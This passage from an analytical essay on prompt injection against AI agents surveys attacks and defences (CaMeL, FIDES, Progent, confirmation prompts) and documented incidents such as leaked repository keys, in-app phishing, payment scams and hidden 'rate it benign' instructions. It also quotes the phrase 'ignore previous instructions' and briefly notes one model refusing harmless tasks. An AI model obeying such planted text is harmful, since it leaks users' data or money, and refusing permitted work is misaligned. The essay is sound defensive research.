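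Practising on a weaker model is less useful because attacks on weak models transferred poorly to strong ones in the Gray Swan competition.

### Who gets the strongest attacker first?

Attack success depends heavily on the attacking model, so developers benefit from being able to use a new model to attack itself before anyone else has access to it. They can also give their internal attackers special privileges. OpenAI let the attacker it used on its Atlas browser read the agent's private reasoning, and considered this an important advantage over outside attackers.

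After release, outsiders can rent the new model, but its safety training and the provider's monitoring should make it harder to misuse. Google's researchers ran Argon without its usual safety classifiers. Criminals are more likely to find a model without such classifiers among open-weight models, which were much weaker attackers. After 150 tries, Argon resisted Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in about 97% of scenarios, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in all of them.

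Open-weight models will probably catch up with Argon's present ability soon. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one is about three months behind the best closed models overall. Epoch AI finds a longer lag in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The cybersecurity lag is probably the better guide here, because Kurakin and colleagues found that models that did well on a software hacking test also tended to be better at injection, though they compared only five models.

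A developer therefore has perhaps three to seven months to replace a model before outsiders can privately run an attacker as strong as the one it was tested against. That may be enough time, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as the company's best model from four months earlier. But there is little time to spare, and the new model protects only customers who switch promptly. A company that keeps an old model for two years because its software depends on it will face attackers several generations ahead of that model.

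This arrangement also requires defenders to keep spending. If OpenAI or Google stopped training against new attackers, their models would probably become steadily easier to manipulate, even if the models never changed.

### Six thousand emails

The public challenge mentioned at the start seems to contradict Google's results. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, then invited strangers to make it reveal the secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had about 15 lines of security instructions. Around 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails, and nobody succeeded. Google's sixteen agents needed at most about 1,150 tries for each attack that beat Argon.

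Feedback may explain most of the difference. Google's agents saw the result of every attempt and built on one another's best drafts. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, describes mostly one-off attempts. Fiu didn't reply to everyone, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with it would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once.

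The number of attacks also made Fiu unusually cautious. After a few hundred, it began skipping emails that looked like injections and wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Irarrázaval restarted it several times. An ordinary assistant that receives one hostile email among hundreds of normal ones gets no such warning.

Irarrázaval, the defender, spent about $500 on the model, or roughly eight cents per email, while the attackers could send their emails almost for free. Google also suspended his account because of the unusual traffic, and it took three days to get it back. An attacker who can't steal anything from an agent may still be able to make it expensive to run.

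Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, takes the 6,000 failed attempts as a sign that developers' training has made injection much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

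## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text

Filters and training are both meant to keep hostile text from manipulating a model. Another approach assumes that some text will succeed and restricts what the agent can do afterwards. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the restrictions, so manipulating the model doesn't remove them.

The best-known design is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent's work between two models. One model makes the plan without access to untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

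### One task, step by step

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example. A user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting at 3pm. CaMeL handles the task like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
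2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, the one without tools, which has to reply in the form of an email address.
4. The address inherits the untrusted label because it came from untrusted messages. Labels can also record who may read a piece of data.
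5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action against a rule. Here the rule forbids sending a message to an address with an untrusted label.

Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling AI assistants to forward the company's files. The planning model never reads it. The quarantined model might be manipulated by it, but that model can't forward anything, and the program contains no step that forwards files. At worst, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the rule stops the outgoing message.

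The rule would also block the message if the address really were Bob's, because genuine and false addresses from the chat get the same label. The agent could ask the user to confirm the address, or the company could keep a staff directory that the rules treat as trusted. Like device attestation, the rule checks where something came from, so it also blocks some legitimate cases.

Because the plan is a program, other software can inspect it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built a tool that does this and sends faulty plans back to the planning model for repair. The tool can catch a forbidden final step before the agent spends money on the earlier ones.

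### What CaMeL guarantees

If the labels are right and the interpreter works correctly, untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, and an action whose labels break a rule can't run. This holds however persuasive the text is and however often the attacker tries.

A rule that forbids an action works the same way however many times an attacker tries, but training a model to resist manipulation offers no such assurance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100.

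But CaMeL doesn't guarantee that what the agent reads or writes is true. If a user asks for a summary of their email, one of the messages can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A report with false sales figures can make a summary wrong without containing any instructions. If the user makes a decision based on the summary, the attacker may get what they wanted without the agent taking any forbidden action.

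An attacker can also misuse an action that the rules allow. The forged invoice that got past PIGuard would work here if the rules accepted the account number printed on it, because the plan already includes a payment. If the plan is to create a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, a hostile email can trigger that step.

CaMeL's labels can be wrong. It labels whatever the user types as trusted, including text copied from a hostile web page. Its interpreter can also leave a trusted label on a value that untrusted data helped to determine. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways for private information to leak indirectly through the program's behaviour.

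### When one agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. The researchers gave CaMeL to three agents: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent notifications. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

An instruction planted in the database reached the coordinator as untrusted data, and neither of the first two agents changed its plan. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction as part of that request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

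The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to one another separately, with the interpreter enforcing the separation. In tests of five models on 949 attack scenarios each, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of scenarios without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the fix. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defense, so the zero is less convincing than the reasoning behind the design.

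This failure fits the prediction from bot scoring that attackers would respond to checks on where text comes from by getting their text into a trusted source. The attacker didn't have to take over an account in this case, because the coordinator passed the text along as its own.

### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data and restricts where it can go. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Combined data gets the stricter version of each label. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both.

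FIDES plans as it goes, whereas CaMeL writes its whole program in advance. FIDES replaces untrusted text with named placeholders, which its planning model can pass to tools without reading the contents. If the planning model opens a placeholder, FIDES treats everything the model does next as influenced by untrusted text, and its rules block most consequential actions.

An agent can often avoid reading untrusted text itself. For example, to find out whether an email requests a meeting, it can have a quarantined model read the email and answer only yes or no. That answer is too short to carry a hidden instruction, although an attacker could still cause a false yes.

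*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's permissions for each task. A language model lists the tools the task needs and the inputs each tool may be given, such as a particular recipient. Ordinary software then checks every action against the list.

In their example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting messages. A logic program checks whether the new permissions allow anything the old ones didn't. If so, the change needs approval. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically. In the researchers' tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

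Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% of test scenarios to 1.0%, even though the software approved every request for more permissions. When a careful person reviewed the permissions instead, no attack succeeded. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL because it sits between the agent and its tools. But it doesn't track where data came from, so a list that allows payments to anyone also allows payments to the attacker.

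### Asking the user first

The simplest limit is to have the agent ask the user before doing anything consequential. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub's coding assistant, which can read on its own but asks before using other tools. The paper warns that frequent requests lead people to approve actions without looking at them.

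The researchers measured how much labels could reduce the interruptions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask about every consequential action completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks without a person's help. FIDES, which asks only when an action would break a rule, completed 50%. The researchers' own version, Prudentia, tells the planning model about the rules so that the model can plan around them. It completed 59%.

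The difference was larger for browser agents, because every click can count as a consequential action. An ordinary agent needed an average of one to nearly four approvals to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia needed none, because it could do both without reading anything that other users had written.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a document instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who skims the email could approve an extra, malicious task without noticing it.

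Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop every malicious action, so their results don't show how safe confirmation is. If a tired user wrongly approved one malicious request in 20, confirmation would stop about as many attacks as a filter that catches 95%, which is useful but well short of a guarantee.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues provide the newest figures for CaMeL, from 112 industrial tasks such as finding the sensors relevant to an overheating compressor. The table combines these with older results for the other designs:

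| Design | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | about 82% | about 52% |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 27% |

The FIDES figures combine results from AgentDojo's four task groups, weighted by the number of tasks in each. Narisetty and colleagues measured the Progent figures while the agent was under attack. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss with GPT-4o, so much of the drop may come from having a weak model write its own permissions.

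CaMeL lowered the five models' scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models lose less. GPT-5.5 lost only five points, but Fable 5 lost 21, more than the much older GPT-4.1. Each figure has a margin of error of six to nine points. Their other test, based on AgentDojo, supports the suggestion better. GPT-4.1 lost 40 points on that test, GPT-5.5 lost 13, and Fable 5 lost seven, excluding the many harmless tasks it refused.

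Most failures occurred because CaMeL has to commit to a plan before it reads any data. If a search shows that the task needs a step that isn't in the plan, CaMeL can't add it. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the other agent's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

AgentDojo probably understates this problem. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL's usefulness fell severely on these tasks, and Progent's fell sharply because choosing the right permissions is harder with more tools. An office might therefore get good results from CaMeL for routine payments but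 poor ones for planning a trip.

The designs also use more computing. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent in its original tests and completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84%. If an undefended attempt costs ten cents, the cost per completed task rises from about 12 cents to 36. For many companies, the extra failures would matter more than the extra 24 cents, because a person has to finish those tasks. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls in Narisetty and colleagues' test, though a cheaper model could write the permissions.

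### The June 2026 adaptive evaluation

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe worried that researchers had tested designs like CaMeL, FIDES and Progent mostly against fixed attacks. Such tests had already made filters look much stronger than they were. They proposed a standard adaptive test for these designs and tried a first version on Progent.

They used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 24 AgentDojo tasks and repeated the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack aimed to make the model that writes Progent's permissions allow the harmful action. The table shows the attack success rate as a share of test scenarios:

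| Tasks | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack did worse than a fixed one, so it probably wasn't very good. The researchers suspect that the wording meant to fool the permission writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one attack template, and they didn't try the natural way to attack a permission system, which is to reach the attacker's goal using only allowed actions. LaunchSafe also builds its own products on this kind of defence.

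Other evidence supports this. Progent's developers reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2% for their own adaptive attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' adapted attacks weakened four of five apparently strong defences, but not Progent. Its record is much better than the filters', though none of these attackers had nearly the resources of Google's agent swarms.

### An employee who will sometimes be fooled

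OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes injection as a type of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away money, information or access. Companies expect customers to fool their support staff occasionally, so they limit the refunds an employee can give. In March 2026 OpenAI argued that agents need similar limits, so that a successful deception does little damage.

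ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url for cases where an attacker successfully manipulates the model. It tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url may fail to recognise a dangerous transfer, so it offers less certainty than a rule that forbids all transfers of private data.

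A cap on losses lowers v, the value of a success in the profit formula. The attacker can make up for this by sending more copies, just as they can when the chance of success falls. In the opening section's invented email campaign, extra emails lose money only if a success is worth less than $2. A cap therefore works best alongside a limit on the number of attempts. Removing the agent's permission to pay strangers, by contrast, can reduce v to almost nothing.

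### Who can afford to withhold authority?

Websites can rarely protect themselves this way. A shop that refused to sell to strangers would lose most of its business, so it has to decide which strangers to trust. It can restrict new accounts, but every restriction drives away some customers.

An agent's owner has more freedom to restrict what the agent can do. An agent that researches products on the public web doesn't need access to the owner's email, and an agent that reads email can draft replies without being able to send them. Both restrictions limit the damage from an attack without the owner having to recognise it.

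Limiting agents is difficult because people want them to do the whole job. OpenAI built an agent into its Atlas browser and later acknowledged that this mode "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises people to use the agent without logging in where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as asking it to deal with their email.

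This advice is sensible, but users who follow all of it lose much of the convenience that makes the agent attractive. It also leaves the choice of permissions to users, who usually know less about the risk than the company does. A company that imposed strict limits on everyone might lose customers to a less cautious rival, which is the race Lawrence described. The evidence for this pressure is mostly indirect, since companies rarely publish how they weigh security against sales.

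The history of web scraping suggested that companies would restrict agents or require approval wherever a single successful attack could do serious damage. The confirmation prompts in ChatGPT and GitHub's assistant fit that prediction so far. Companies may be tempted to remove these prompts if customers tire of them. But labels and rules could give companies a commercial reason to adopt stronger protection, because an agent that can show an action is safe doesn't have to interrupt the user for approval.

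## Injection attacks outside the laboratory

Permission limits slow users down and leave some tasks unfinished. Whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how often people actually attack agents. Planted instructions are easy to find, but few victims are known. In May 2026, the security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims.

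### Planted instructions on the public web

The best count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, archived in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about injection. Removing these left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The sites' own operators had written about four fifths of these injections.

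The researchers added about 3,300 injections from two services that scan internet servers, and sorted the whole collection by purpose. Some injections had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Overriding the model for no clear reason | 2,632 |
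| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The most common injected text was an instruction to return random numbers. Many of the people who write such text are website owners trying to keep out scrapers, so they are defending against bots with the same method that attackers use to manipulate AI agents. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted only the model's own instructions.

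Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the injections to 13 models that were supposed to summarise the page. Small open models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of trials and closed models in 0.6%. This usually meant doing something like answering in German, so even these figures are weak evidence about harm.

A search for known phrases works best on crude attempts. It misses pages behind a login, pages that show hostile text only to AI agents, and attacks that read like ordinary business correspondence.

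Google ran a similar search and also found mostly pranks, experiments, and attempts to influence AI recommendations. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the totals, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

### Check Point's fivefold rise

Counts from business traffic are closer to what agents read. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* found that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point's promotional material for the report, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, presents this in a headline as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections.

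The report argues more cautiously that the pattern suggests a rise in injection, because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive through documents and agents. But the count would also include a long jailbreak pasted in by a user, and it might miss a short injection in a web page.

The rise could also have causes other than crime. Companies may have started using more agents, which feed longer texts to their models. A few customers may have tested their own systems with thousands of sample attacks, or Check Point may have improved its detector. False alarms are another possible cause. The detectors discussed earlier wrongly flagged roughly 1–3% of clean text at their usual settings, and a detector with that error rate would flag 1% of prompts even if there were no attacks.

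I am inclined to believe that injection increased in spring 2026, since Google's figures also suggest an increase, but not that it increased fivefold.

 

### Three demonstrations by researchers

Most of the incidents documented in detail are demonstrations. Each shows what one agent's permissions made possible, but they are almost no evidence of how often criminals try the same thing.

In December 2025 Rein Daelman of Aikido Security attacked the public code repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), he controlled only the text of an issue, a kind of bug report that outsiders can file. The agent that processed issues could run commands and had access to the repository's secret keys, and the planted text got it to reveal several of them, including access tokens for Google's cloud. Google patched the flaw within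 four days. An agent that sorts bug reports from strangers rarely needs such keys, so permission limits could have prevented this leak even if the model had followed the planted instructions.

The second target was the assistant in the app of Bunq, a European bank with more than 20 million customers. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a customer €0.02 with an injection in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The researchers were working with Bunq to secure the assistant, and no criminal was involved.

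A real attacker would still have needed the customer to fall for the message. Delivery at two cents a message is also fairly expensive for this field. Reaching all 20 million customers would cost €400,000, and the bank could trace the account each transfer came from.

Within about ten days in July 2026, four research teams published ways to break AI agents (Constantin 2026, *AI agent security*). One of the teams, at Manifold Security, showed that a hostile browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension faked a click on one of nine built-in tasks, and Claude's software never checked whether the click was real. This is closer to a conventional software bug than to prompt injection, because the attacker didn't plant text for the model to read. Unlike most injections, this flaw has a complete fix, which is to check that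 the click is real.

### What criminals have tried

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents a scam aimed at coding agents. The attacker built a website that looked like documentation for a Python package and filled it with search terms so that agents would find it. In hidden text, the attacker told the agent that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and gave it a way to pay by card or cryptocurrency.

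Zscaler tested the page on an agent that could make payments without a spending limit, and the agent paid when running on 4 of the 26 models tested. The test used no real money, and Zscaler didn't identify any victims. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were for larger amounts and may have come from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human developers, so the attacker wasn't relying on agents alone.

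Later accounts made the scam sound more successful. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says that the campaigns caused financial losses, a claim that Zscaler's post doesn't support.

Adding up reports from different security companies would also count some attacks twice. One site, which tries to make agents buy running shoes, was among the twelve cases in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* before Zscaler linked it to the scam. Another of those cases, a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also on a list of sites from the security company Forcepoint, which OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reproduces.

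Scholten and Filar's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) reports that almost all the injections their company sees in email are meant to make AI security tools classify a malicious message as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an example from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with a hidden instruction for any language model to rate it "benign".

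It makes sense for phishers to target security filters, even though a filter can't send files or spend money. A fooled filter lets a scam through to a person, and phishers already know how to make money from people, so they don't have to find an agent with valuable permissions.

It isn't clear whether the trick works. A source who had seen a few dozen different examples in one week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". Sublime Security, where Scholten and Filar work, thinks that enough harmless-looking hidden text could change the verdict when the other signs of fraud are weak.

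On 22 October 2026 Sublime observed criminals targeting agents that summarise or act on email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mainly to financial controllers and supposedly approved by executives at the recipients' own companies. The emails offered a 10% discount that was about to expire and contained hidden instructions that only software could read. The rest of the campaign was ordinary invoice fraud, so it could succeed even if every agent ignored those instructions.

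### Is there a market for injections?

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. It drew on Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which found sellers on closed forums advertising software that produces emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

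Injection tools have a published price, but they are a different kind of product from a CAPTCHA answer. A CAPTCHA-solving service sells a result, and the customer learns within seconds whether the website accepted it, while injection sellers offer text that may or may not work on a given agent. In that respect, their tools are more like the forum-spam program Xrumer than the services that solved its CAPTCHAs.

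An advertised price also doesn't prove that anyone is buying. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the instructions in one sample PDF as the attacker intended. Rapid7 similarly notes that few outsiders have verified the abilities of GhostGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. A seller can make money from criminals whether or not the tool works.

Researchers could find out by subscribing and testing the output on common agents, much as Motoyama and colleagues tested solving services. A price per hijacked agent or stolen inbox would be better evidence, because a seller who is paid by results has to cover the cost of failures. If that price rose over several years, defences would probably be working. Proofpoint describes no such offer, which is weak evidence that injection isn't yet a dependable business, though criminals with a working method may keep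 it to themselves.

### Real figures in the profit formula

The $3 scam and the $88,000 invoices allow a rough use of the profit formula:

| Term | Fake licence page | Invoice with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| F, finding the attack | Unknown; a tool costs about $150 a month | Unknown; a tool costs about $150 a month |
| N, deliveries | Unknown | Unknown |
| p, chance of success | Unknown; 4 of 26 models paid in a test | Unknown |
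| v, value of a success | $3 | Up to about $88,000 |
| c, cost of a delivery | Close to zero | Close to zero, since the criminal is sending the email anyway |

If the owner of the licence page pays for a $150 subscription, they need 50 payments a month to cover it. If agents pay as often as the models in Zscaler's test did, that requires 325 visits from agents that can spend money freely. If only one visiting agent in 1,000 can do so, the page needs 325,000 agent visits a month, which seems implausible for an obscure Python package. Someone who writes the page without buying a tool only has to recover the price of a domain, so the scam may be worth trying, but it is unlikely to earn them a living.

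The invoice is very different. If the criminal keeps half of an $88,000 payment and sends 1,000 emails a month, the subscription pays for itself when the hidden text produces one additional payment for every 293,000 emails. On these numbers, almost any fraudster should be willing to try it. The main drawback is that honest invoices rarely contain invisible instructions, so the text gives a filter another reason to block the email and could lower p overall.

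This may explain why criminals have mostly added injections to existing frauds. Adding the text costs little, and the fraud still works if the injection fails. Criminals who rely entirely on hijacking agents have to recover all their costs from those agents.

### Why known losses are so small

Google's cooperating attackers beat even a strong model in a third of test scenarios, but confirmed victims outside the laboratory are rare. One reason is that laboratory tests give agents capabilities that make them worth attacking. Zscaler, for example, had to give its agent a payment tool and remove the spending limit. Google adds that, until recently, even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably.

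Laboratory attackers also see the result of each attempt, which makes it much easier to improve the next one. Someone who plants text on a web page may learn nothing unless money or data arrives. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in their study and found that 66% of those available from a year earlier already contained an injection. Many of these injections were probably notices against scraping, which don't need revising, but the finding doesn't suggest that attackers keep adapting.

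Criminals also have other ways to make money. Proofpoint speculates that they have little incentive to change methods while deceiving people remains so effective. Business email compromise alone caused $3 billion in reported losses in 2025, and it works whether or not the victim uses an agent.

Some losses must also go unnoticed. A hijacked agent uses its owner's login, so the records may show only an authorised payment or an ordinary email with an attachment. The victim might blame an employee or never find out. The number of confirmed cases is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

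These reasons would hold even if agents were bad at resisting injection, and several could weaken quickly. Google expects attacks to grow as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work. Agents' limited authority is one of the main reasons losses have stayed small, so a company that treats those losses as proof of safety and gives its agents more authority would be removing that protection.

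## What favours attackers and what favours defenders

Known losses from injection are small partly because criminals have barely tried it, so these losses are a poor guide to what will happen once more criminals do. Another way to forecast is to ask which features of older contests helped attackers or defenders, and whether injection shares them.

In the table, D means that a feature mostly helped defenders, A means that it mostly helped attackers, and = means that it helped both about equally. A dash means that the feature doesn't apply or that there is too little evidence. The last column covers attacks outside the laboratory.

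| Feature | Text CAPTCHAs | Image CAPTCHAs | Bot scoring | Scraping | Spam | Injection filters | Model training | Permission limits | Live injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates, who recognises | D | = | A | A | A | A | = | D | A |
| Who adapts last | D | A | = | A | D | A | = | D | – |
| Who sees failures | = | A | A | A | D | A | A | D | = |
| Cost of another try | = | = | D | A | = | A | = | D | A |
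| Damage from one success | D | D | D | D | = | A | A | D | A |
| Burden on legitimate users | A | A | = | A | D | A | D | A | – |
| Reach of a single fix | D | D | D | = | D | D | D | = | – |
| Lawsuits and payment bans | A | A | A | = | D | – | – | – | = |
| Withholding what attackers want | A | A | A | A | A | – | – | D | D |
| Who has the stronger AI first | – | A | – | – | D | – | D | – | – |

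Adding up the letters would be misleading because some features matter far more than others, several letters were close calls, and the four injection columns describe the same contest from different angles.

### Recognition, adaptation and feedback

In both bot detection and prompt injection, the side that has to recognise the other's work is at a disadvantage. The evidence for this is good, because the disadvantage changed sides when the roles did. Software struggled to read text CAPTCHAs when websites wrote the puzzles, and websites now struggle to detect bots that design their own disguises. The disadvantage isn't decisive, though, since email providers have contained bulk spam despite having to recognise it. Limits on an agent's permissions avoid the problem, because a rule against sending files applies however an email is worded.

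The side that can adapt last has an advantage, if it can do so quickly enough. Websites had this advantage when reCAPTCHA could change its pictures within about 40 days, but they lost much of it to solvers that learn from each new puzzle. In prompt injection, the attacker has the advantage whenever the defence stays fixed, as tests of twelve published defences showed.

It is less clear who has the advantage when a company keeps updating its defences. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google can change central rules, such as which tools an agent may use in sequence, faster than it can retrain a model. Google also generates variants of each new attack to retrain its detectors. Gavish gives no response times, so we can't tell whether these updates arrive before an attacker profits.

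Bot operators usually learn at once whether they got in, which helps them improve. Prompt injection attackers get this feedback only if they practise on a private copy of the target. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could learn from each try succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent tries, especially when the number of tries was large.

David C recommends that companies watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. This could help defenders a lot, but only if attackers practise on the live system. The laboratory evidence on feedback is strong, but we know little about where criminals practise.

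### Repeated tries and single successes

Cheap retries help attackers in both bot detection and prompt injection. The evidence is stronger for bots, because CAPTCHA answers have had published prices since 2007. For prompt injection, the cost of each attempt is still a guess, and the risk of losing an account may matter more than that cost.

The two contests differ more in how much damage one successful attack can do. A bot that evades detection usually does little damage on its own, which favours defenders, but a single prompt injection can do much more, which favours attackers. We can be fairly sure of this difference because it follows from the access people give their agents.

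Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that defenders get more chances than this suggests. They divide an attack into seven steps:

1. The hostile text enters the system.
2. It gets the model past its safety training.
3. It gets the model to reveal what it has access to.
4. It stays in the agent's memory or stored data.
5. It fetches new commands from the attacker.
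6. It spreads to other users or systems.
7. It causes the harm the attacker wanted.

A defender who assumes that the first step will succeed can still interrupt a later one, but attackers can skip steps. In one demonstration described in the paper, an attack that skipped the third and fifth steps used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant open Zoom and secretly stream video of the user. An email that persuades an agent to forward tax documents needs even fewer steps. The chance to interrupt later steps is therefore most useful against elaborate attacks, such as a worm that spreads between mailboxes.

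### Who bears the costs?

Any burden on legitimate users helps attackers, because it limits how strict a defence can be. This is well supported for both contests. Researchers have timed people solving CAPTCHAs and counted the tasks that agents fail under protection. CaMeL caused between 5 and 44 extra failures per hundred tasks. Training is the main exception. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became much more robust without losing any ordinary abilities, though smaller models in academic tests sometimes lost a lot of theirs.

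A fix that reaches many customers helps defenders in both contests. The best evidence is Gmail's spam filter, while the evidence for agents comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Central fixes help less with setting permission limits, because each business has to decide what its own agents need to do.

Bot attacks and agent hijacking differ in who suffers the losses. A website that chooses a weak bot defence has to deal with the fake accounts and stolen pages itself. An agent's developer chooses much of its defence, but the user loses the money or files. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley note that American banks generally protect consumers from losses to fraudulent transfers, which gives the banks a reason to get good at catching fraud. If developers had to repay users whose agents were hijacked, they would have a similar reason to limit agents' permissions.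 Without such a rule, they may tolerate more injection than their customers would.

### Courts, banks and permissions

Legal and financial pressure has had mixed results against bots. Services have openly sold CAPTCHA answers for well over a decade, and lawsuits have worked mainly against scrapers with a business to lose. The choice of target matters a great deal. Sellers of almost everything advertised in spam depended on three banks, so pressure on those banks could disrupt most of the trade.

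When an injection succeeds, banks may be able to stop or reverse a payment, but nobody can reverse the theft of a file. This difference probably favours defenders when the target is money, and attackers when it is anything else. That conclusion rests mostly on analogy, because there are so few confirmed victims.

Defenders can also withhold what the attacker wants, which is their clearest advantage against prompt injection and one that websites rarely have. There is strong evidence that such limits work where a rule forbids the harmful action outright. We know much less about whether companies will keep the limits once customers complain.

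### The better AI

In bot detection, progress in AI has mostly helped attackers, though spam filters have benefited too.

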